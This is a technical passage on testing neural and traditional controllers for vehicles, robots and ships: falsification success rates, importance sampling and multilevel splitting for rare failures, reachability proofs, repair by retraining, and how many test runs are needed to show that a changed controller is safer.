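The Part-X and random sampling intervals overlap in the last two rows but not in the first four. Random sampling falsified 17 fixed-format requirements for which the checker didn't reject Part-X's counterexamples. The two intervals don't overlap on 12 of these, with Part-X too low on two and too high on ten. Intervals with true 95% coverage would almost never miss this often.

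A difference in the permitted inputs is unlikely to explain these gaps. Part-X and random sampling needed similar numbers of simulations on several of these requirements, for example 153.7 and 156.6 for the speed limit of 35. If 5.8% of inputs violated that requirement, random sampling would need only about 17 simulations on average.

The zero for second gear probably comes from the whole-number gear signal, which also misled LLM-Falsifier's search. When many inputs share the same positive robustness value, a smooth model can classify a whole region as satisfying the requirement with high confidence, even though scattered inputs in it violate the requirement. Another difficulty is the number of input values. The five-car model has two inputs with 20 segments each, so 40 values in total. Halving each value's range once would create about a trillion regions, and Part-X has 2,000 simulations,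 so the smooth model has to extrapolate over nearly all of the space.

On the condenser under the free rule, Part-X also gives an upper limit of zero, although FReaK had found ten counterexamples. This conflict is less certain than the one for second gear because the two tools may have used different signal shapes, but it is still a good reason to check any model-based limit against plain random samples.

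### Estimating the probability of rare failures

Corso and colleagues' survey covers importance sampling and multilevel splitting, two families of methods that estimate the probability of failure directly. Like a falsifier, both concentrate simulations on dangerous inputs, but they also account for how probable those inputs are in use.

**Importance sampling** draws inputs from a different distribution, called the proposal, which makes failures more common. It then gives each simulation a weight to correct for this:

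weight = probability of the input in use / probability of the input under the proposal

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of all failing simulations, divided by the total number of simulations.

Suppose emergency braking occurs in one real drive in 1,000, and a controller fails in 10% of those drives and never in others. Its failure probability is then 0.0001. In 1,000 ordinary random simulations, the tester would probably see no failures. If half the simulations include emergency braking instead, about 50 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure probability is 50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001. The typical error is about 14% of that estimate, and ordinary random sampling would need roughly 500,000 simulations to be as precise.

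A falsifier could find the same 50 failures, but the tester couldn't use them to estimate the probability of failure without knowing how likely the falsifier was to choose each input.

The best proposal distribution would draw only failing inputs, in proportion to how likely they are in use. Nobody can construct it in advance, because that requires knowing where all the failures are and their total probability. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, approximates it with the cross-entropy method. The method draws a batch of inputs, shifts the proposal towards those that failed, and repeats.

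The proposal can miss a group of failures. In the braking example, suppose the controller also failed in one gentle drive in 1,000, and the tester never simulated gentle driving. The estimate would still be about 0.0001, but the true failure probability would be about 0.0011. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) makes the general point that a learned proposal is only as good as its coverage of the rare failures, which someone has to certify.

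A common precaution is to draw some inputs from the real distribution and the rest from the proposal. If half come from the real distribution, no importance weight can exceed 2, and every kind of failure has some chance of turning up. A small sample may still miss a rare kind of failure, but a proper confidence limit accounts for this.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this combination to certify a set of starting states. It first explores the set with a surrogate model and uses Gaussian processes to identify an area where failures seem likely. It then samples from a mixture distribution that favours that area and calculates an upper limit on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level.

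Part-X also uses Gaussian processes, but it computes its limits from the model's own predictions, so a wrong model can produce wrong limits. The importance-sampling method uses the model only to help decide where to sample, and computes its limit from the outcomes of weighted simulations. A poor model then makes the limit looser, but the limit remains valid as long as the weights are correct and the final samples are new.

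The method used to calculate the limits also needs testing on events whose probabilities are already known. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested their importance-sampling method on language models, comparing its results with independent probability estimates for more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. Similar tests on simulated controllers with known failure probabilities would show whether a method's limits hold as often as their stated confidence level implies.

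### A learned controller that rarely fails

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies importance sampling to a learned controller for the Go2, a four-legged robot. With uniformly sampled scenarios, the baseline controller failed in about 0.036% of simulated episodes, or about one in 2,800. Collecting 100 failures this way would take about 280,000 episodes and estimate the failure rate with a typical error of 10%.

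Physical testing would be even less informative at that rate, because 50 episodes with a real robot would have only about a 2% chance of including a failure. Fifty successes in a row would be the normal result for this controller, and about as likely for one that failed a tenth as often.

The study uses a proposal that favours critical scenarios but leaves every scenario some chance of selection. If the method changes the scenario at several steps of an episode, it multiplies the weights of those steps, and in long episodes the product can become very large or very small. Over 500 steps, a weight of 1.02 at each step gives a total of about 20,000, while a weight of 0.98 gives about 0.00004. A single failure with a very large weight can then dominate the estimate. Changing only the starting state avoids the multiplication, because each episode then has one weight.

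The rate of 0.036% describes uniformly sampled scenarios. A robot might fail much less often if it spends most of its time on flat office floors, or much more often if it climbs wet stairs every day. Importance sampling can estimate the failure probability in either case, but only if the tester knows how common each kind of scenario is.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. In cruise control, a simulated drive can't violate the safe distance without first coming close to it. A tester could estimate the failure probability in these steps:

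1. Simulate 1,000 drives with realistic inputs and keep the 100 with the lowest robustness values. Suppose all of these are below 12 metres.
2. Make 1,000 new drives by changing the inputs of those 100 at random. The method accepts and rejects changes so that the new inputs stay as realistic as the originals and the robustness value stays below 12.
3. Keep the lowest 100 again, which might all be below 6 metres, and repeat.
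4. Stop when at least a tenth of the drives in a batch have a negative robustness value.

If this happens in the fourth batch, with exactly a tenth of the drives in violation, the estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001. The whole procedure takes 4,000 simulations, and plain random sampling with the same number would find a violation only about a third of the time.

Unlike importance sampling, multilevel splitting doesn't need a proposal designed around known failures, but it needs a robustness value that falls gradually before a failure. The gear-change requirements have few useful levels. Multilevel splitting can also miss a failure that starts from an ordinary-looking drive. Suppose one path leads gradually from a gap of 12 metres down to 6, while a sensor fault causes a sudden collision from a gap of 40. The first step would discard nearly all the drives that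 could lead to the sensor fault. Repeating the procedure several times can reveal such problems if the estimates differ widely, but not if every repetition misses the same failure.

Both methods estimate the failure probability of the simulated system, so an inaccurate simulator or a poor record of real inputs affects the estimate. In the importance-sampling example, the failure probability would double if emergency braking occurred in one drive in 500 instead of one in 1,000, even with the same simulations.

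### What formal verification can prove

A proof that no permitted input makes the model violate the requirement would show that the model's violating fraction and its failure probability under every distribution of permitted inputs are zero. No number of simulations without a violation can show this when there are infinitely many permitted inputs.

ARCH-COMP has a separate category for such proofs. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compares five tools on 12 benchmarks, all with neural controllers. The tools use reachability analysis, which starts with a set of states and calculates, step by step, a set that is certain to contain every state the closed loop can reach. If that set contains no unsafe states, the requirement holds for every starting state.

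A tool can also prove a violation. CORA, one of the five, first simulates random runs. If a run violates the requirement, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis to rule out a numerical error. CORA proved that the requirement held in 14 of 23 test cases and was violated in seven, and couldn't decide the other two.

These are some of its results:

| System | Hidden layers of the network | State variables | Simulated time | Result | Computing time |
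|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle model of a car | 1 layer of 500 neurons | 4 | 10 s | Proved | 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 layers of 64 | 12 | 5 s | Proved | 30 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 2 layers of 64 | 4 | 6 s | Proved | 423 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2 layers of 64 | 4 | 6 s | Proved | 2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 | 4 | 40 s | Undecided | 100 s |

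The networks have at most a few hundred neurons, and the requirements cover a few seconds to 40 seconds. The difficulty of a proof depends on training as well as size. The two navigation controllers have the same structure, but the proof took about 200 times as long for the one with standard training. The other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, which made its behaviour easier to enclose.

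A controller can be safe even if the result is "undecided". In the docking example, the simulations appeared stable, but the calculated set grew until it was too large to prove anything. Each step must include a margin for approximation, and these margins can build up over many steps.

A proof also covers only the conditions written into it. CORA proved in 3 seconds that a neural cruise control with five layers of 20 neurons keeps a safe distance. The proof covers a range of starting conditions, including every position of the car ahead from 90 to 110 metres and small ranges of speed. But it covers only the first 5 seconds of one manoeuvre, in which the car ahead suddenly brakes at a fixed setting. Song and colleagues' falsifiers could miss a violation, but they searched many manoeuvres lasting 50 seconds and so tested the controller in situations that this proof leaves out.

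The starting set can shrink too. For a cart that balances a pole, CORA succeeded only after reducing the range of each of the four state variables to 40% of the original. The proof therefore covers only 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, of the original volume.

These benchmarks don't cover the competition's steam condenser. Its network is recurrent, while the verified controllers are all feedforward networks, which have no memory of earlier steps. Its steam flow can also keep changing throughout the 35 seconds. Since FReaK has found real violations, no correct tool could prove that this controller meets its requirement under the free rule. Verification could still help identify a smaller set of steam flows for which the requirement always holds.

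## Can the metrics show that a changed controller is safer?

Engineers who find a counterexample usually change the controller and run the falsifier again. A lower success rate the second time may mean the new controller is safer. But the drop may also be due to chance, or the new controller may now fail mainly on inputs that this falsifier rarely tries.

### Hybrids of learned and traditional controllers

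One possible change is to keep the old controller and combine it with a new one. Song and colleagues did this for four of their nine systems: cruise control, fuel control, the water tank and the chemical reactor. They took the idea from safety standards for road vehicles, which recommend duplicating important components. They tried three designs:

- **Random switching** picks one of the two controllers at random to issue the commands, and picks again every 0.1 seconds or every second.
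- **Averaging** sends the plant the mean of the two commands.
- **Switching by situation** follows a fixed rule. If one controller has a small average error and the other recovers faster from a disturbance, the rule can hand over to the second whenever the error passes a threshold.

They then ran the same four falsifiers on the hybrids, again with 30 runs of up to 300 simulations. The table gives the number of successful runs on cruise control.

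| Cruise controller | Nelder-Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| DDPG network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hybrid, switching by situation | 0 | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Hybrid, random every 0.1 s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hybrid, random every 1 s | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hybrid, averaging | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Song and colleagues write that all the hybrids did better than the traditional controller. The CMA-ES results strongly support this for three of the four, since a fall from 16 successful falsifications to one or none is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.00002 for 16 against 1). Under Nelder-Mead, the averaging hybrid did slightly worse, with four successful falsifications to the traditional controller's three, but a difference of one run could easily be chance.

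The evidence for switching by situation is much weaker. A fall from 16 successes to 11 is about 1.3 standard errors, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.30.

The falsification results don't support Song and colleagues' recommendation of switching by situation over the other two designs. On cruise control, this hybrid failed in 13 of 120 runs, more than any other hybrid, and on the reactor it failed in 25, compared with one for averaging. The recommendation must be based on other scores, such as the average error.

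The traditional controller is also a weak baseline. On cruise control, the best hybrid had the same success counts as the DDPG network alone. On each of the other three systems, none of the 120 runs falsified at least one of the networks alone. So no hybrid in the study was harder to falsify than the best network alone on the same system.

On fuel control, one hybrid was far worse than the controller it was meant to improve. In 29 of 30 runs, Nelder-Mead found a counterexample for the hybrid that switched at random every second, and CMA-ES found one in all 30, although neither had found any for the traditional controller. No counterexample was found for the other three fuel hybrids in any run. Song and colleagues blame the one-second hybrid's failures on the long interval between switches, which makes the control inconsistent. With an interval of 0.1 seconds, the plant probably has little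 time to respond to either controller alone, so the result is close to averaging the two.

Random switching also means that the same input can pass in one simulation and fail in the next. Unless the tester saves the hybrid's random choices along with the input, one replay can't show whether an engineer has fixed the failure.

### Retraining on corrected failures

Another option is to retrain the network on its own failures. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *AutoRepair*, tested this on six neural controllers, two each for cruise control, fuel control and the water tank. Their method has four steps:

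1. Simulate the controller on 10,000 random inputs and collect the violations.
2. For each violation, find when it starts and ends. Only commands issued before the end can have caused it.
3. Search for a short replacement for some of those commands, so that the system meets the requirement while the commands change as little as possible. A genetic algorithm does this by simulating many candidates.
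4. Add the corrected drives to the training data and retrain the network.

If the car brakes too late, for example, the replacement makes it brake earlier, and the network then learns from the earlier braking. The search usually returns several corrections, so Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one: taking the correction that meets the requirement by the smallest margin, taking the one closest to the original commands, or picking at random among those that meet the requirement.

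They tested the old and new controllers on 1,000 further random inputs. The table converts their safety rates into numbers of violations.

| Controller | Before | Smallest margin | Closest commands | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 26 | 240 | 21 | 29 |
| Cruise control 2 | 159 | 33 | 181 | 277 |
| Fuel control 1 | 146 | 163 | 37 | 4 |
| Fuel control 2 | 145 | 81 | 185 | 97 |
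| Water tank 1 | 160 | 142 | 141 | 75 |
| Water tank 2 | 23 | 22 | 22 | 19 |

Retraining worked best on the first fuel controller, where violations fell from 146 to 4. But six of the 18 retrained controllers violated the requirement more often than before, including one cruise controller that violated it nine times as often as before. Although every correction in the training data was safe in itself, retraining adjusts the weights of the whole network, so it can also change how the controller behaves in drives that were already safe.

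Lyu and colleagues report that the safety rate on the test inputs rose by between 0.4 and 14.2 percentage points. For each controller, they used the best of the three choices, picked by its result. This selection favours lucky results. Suppose an engineer retrains a controller five times, all five versions have a true falsification success rate of 50%, and each gets ten falsification runs. The version with the fewest successes will have about three on average, so it will look much safer than the others even though it isn't. Testing the chosen version again on new inputs corrects for this.

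The totals also don't show how many drives changed outcome. On the first cruise controller, violations fell from 26 to 21 with the closest commands. The new controller may have fixed five failures and added none, or it may have fixed all 26 and added 21. Both controllers received the same inputs, so testers can count fixed and newly broken cases separately and should report both.

Most of the other performance scores changed little after retraining with the smallest margin. The second cruise controller kept nearly the same speed and distance travelled, but the second fuel controller had a larger error than before. Correcting the second cruise controller's 1,800 violations took about a million seconds of computing, or almost 12 days on one machine.

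### Training against a falsifier

Researchers can also use a falsifier during training. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, trained a neural network to steer a ship under the international rules for avoiding collisions. The rules they used apply when the ship must give way to one other vessel, and require it to change course noticeably and in time.

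In each round of training, a falsifier creates 16 scenarios by choosing the other vessel's movements, using up to 320 simulations for each scenario. The other vessel has to obey its own rules, so that any violation is the network's fault. The network trains on scenarios from a pool of 1,024, in which the new ones replace the oldest.

The rule "If another ship is crossing, give way" is satisfied whenever no ship is crossing, so the overall robustness value alone gives a falsifier little guidance for creating an encounter. Müller and colleagues therefore measure the two parts of the rule separately. The falsifier first brings the ships into an encounter where the rule applies, then searches for a violation.

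They trained networks with three falsifiers: CMA-ES, simulated annealing and particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate inputs towards the best ones found so far. Networks trained on random scenarios served as the baseline. They ran training ten times for each method, with different random seeds. The table shows the average results on 10,000 new random scenarios.

| Result on random scenarios | Random training | CMA-ES | Particle swarm | Simulated annealing |
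|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule applied | 21.0% | 37.6% | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| Ship obeyed, when a rule applied | 78.3% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| No violation, all scenarios | 95.7% | 96.3% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Ship reached its goal | 75.1% | 45.6% | 46.7% | 44.3% |

In encounters where a rule applied, the ships trained with a falsifier obeyed it much more often, by a margin far larger than the variation between seeds. But they also got into such encounters more often, so the share of all scenarios with a violation fell only from 4.3% to between 3.4% and 3.7%. This is weak evidence of a real improvement, because the seeds vary by about one percentage point. The reduction in violations per voyage would be much smaller than one would expect from the 78% and 90%.

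The ships reached their goal much less often, in about 45% of scenarios instead of 75%. Müller and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between following the rules and reaching the goal, and their example routes show wider turns. The time limit may also have contributed. A scenario lasts 20 minutes and the goal is roughly 8 to 12 kilometres away, so a ship at its normal speed of 7.5 to 10 metres per second has little time for a detour. Müller and colleagues also tuned the training settings for the baseline and reused them for the other networks, which might do better with their own settings.

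A success rate for the give-way rules would not show this loss, just as the success rate did not show the DDPG cruise control's less accurate speed. Testers should therefore also compare how well the two versions do their job on the same inputs.

### Repairs that protect what already works

Some repair methods try to avoid introducing new failures. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) defines the repair problem so that the repaired controller must still complete its task from every starting state where the original did. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, search for new values for the faulty weights that fix the failing tests without breaking the passing ones. Running every test for every candidate would be slow, so they use a rule of thumb to skip some of these runs.

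Tests can check only the cases they contain. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses formal verification instead. Its method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the possible states into finitely many cells and issue one fixed command in each. It starts with a reachability analysis. If some reachable states are unsafe, it looks for a different command at the step just before the violation. If no command there would help, for example because a car is already going too fast to stop, it tries the step before that. It then changes the commands only in the affected cells.

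On a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved that none of them would ever hit the car ahead. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so making the controllers safe didn't reduce their performance here. By comparison, retraining ordinary networks with STLGym, which builds rewards from temporal-logic requirements, was unstable, and none of the resulting controllers was safe in every simulation.

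The proof covers a simple case in which the car ahead drives at a constant speed. Kresse and colleagues also tested only systems with few state variables, and they name larger systems as the main challenge.

Retesting with simulations could hardly have detected an improvement in another of their controllers, which steers a car, because it had no failures in 1,000 simulations before the repair. Yet the verifier couldn't prove it safe and found a possible violation after three steps. This may have been a real but rare failure, or it may have come from the safety margins in the calculation. After ReachECO changed 39 cells, the verifier could prove the controller safe.

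### Why the retest needs a different falsifier

Developing and testing a controller with the same tool can mislead engineers, as the fuel-control hybrid shows. S-TaLiRo's two algorithms falsified the traditional controller in 20 of 60 runs and the hybrid that switched every second in none, so a team using only S-TaLiRo would have reported a complete success. But Breach falsified the traditional controller in none of its 60 runs and the same hybrid in 59 of 60.

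Nobody had trained that hybrid against S-TaLiRo. The risk is greater when engineers retrain a network on a falsifier's counterexamples, because the network learns to handle the kinds of input that falsifier tends to find. The falsifier's success rate can then fall sharply while the controller still fails on other kinds of input.

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) gives direct evidence of such remaining failures. In its experiments, a falsifier supplied counterexamples for repair until it could find no more, and then a verifier took over. The verifier often found more counterexamples, so several more repairs were necessary. On a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, one of the falsifiers generally found no counterexamples. However, these experiments tested networks on single inputs, not in a closed loop.

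Müller and colleagues also tested their ships on 10,000 difficult scenarios drawn from the pools that the falsifiers had built during training. When a rule applied, the baseline obeyed it in 36% of these scenarios, and the ships trained with a falsifier obeyed it in at least 72%. This gain is much larger than the one on random scenarios, but the test favours the ships trained with a falsifier.

There were 30 such networks, so each had trained on only about a thirtieth of the test set, and few of the scenarios can have been exact repeats. But the rest came from the same three falsifiers and range of starting positions, so they resembled the training scenarios. The random scenarios are a stricter test of these networks because they resemble the baseline's training scenarios instead. Another test would be to use only the other two falsifiers to attack the networks trained with CMA-ES.

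A good retest has several parts, each of which can reveal a different problem:

- **Old counterexamples.** Replaying them takes one simulation each and shows whether the known failures are gone. Small variations on them show whether the controller has learned only the exact cases.
- **Fresh random seeds.** With the old seeds, a falsifier may begin with the same inputs as before, and some of these may have been in the training data.
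- **A falsifier kept out of training.** It should search in a different way from the one used in training. Once engineers retrain on its counterexamples, it no longer counts as independent, and they need another one.
- **New uniform random inputs.** Training against a falsifier doesn't bias the estimate of the violating fraction that they give.

If the retest finds new counterexamples, the tester should also run them on the old controller. If both versions fail on an input, the problem existed before the change but had not been found. If only the new version fails, the change introduced the failure.

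### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose a falsifier succeeds in 80% of runs on the old controller, and the engineers want to know whether a change has reduced this to 50%. They should choose the number of runs before they start, because testers who stop as soon as the result looks good will often stop when it is good only by chance.

The usual target is a power of 80%, which means that the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. With a two-sided threshold of 0.05 for the p-value, the number of runs per controller is approximately

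n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the power. For 80% and 50%, p̄ is 0.65:

- First term: 1.96 × √0.455 = 1.32
- Second term: 0.84 × √0.41 = 0.54
- n = (1.32 + 0.54)² / 0.3² = 38.4, which rounds up to 39

So each controller needs about 39 runs, or about 45 if the tester uses the stricter Fisher's exact test. With ten runs per controller, as in the competition, the chance of detecting the difference is about 25%, or 13% with Fisher's test. With the 30 runs that Song and colleagues used, the chance is about 69%.

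| Success rate, old controller | Success rate, new controller | Runs needed per controller |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10 |
| 90% | 50% | 20 |
| 80% | 50% | 39 |
| 53% | 37% | 139 |
| 80% | 70% | 294 |

Ten runs are enough to detect only a very large change. The fourth row shows CMA-ES's rates on the traditional cruise control and on the hybrid that switches by situation. If those were the true rates, Song and colleagues would have needed more than four times as many runs to detect the difference reliably.

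Choosing the simulation budget well can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to detect an improvement. Suppose a change reduces the share of violating inputs from 5% to 1%, and the tester uses uniform random sampling. With 300 simulations per run, the success rate falls only from almost 100% to 95%, and detecting that drop takes about 155 runs per controller. With 30 simulations per run, it falls from 79% to 26%, and 13 runs per controller are enough. Testers should therefore try a few budgets on the old controller first and choose one at which the falsifier succeeds often but not always.

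These figures apply to one old controller and one new one. They don't show whether a retraining method generally makes controllers safer, because the result of retraining also depends on chance. Running a falsifier 39 times on one retrained network gives a good estimate for that network, but the network is only one example of what the method produces. To judge the method, engineers have to repeat the retraining with different seeds, as Müller and colleagues did ten times, and test every resulting network.
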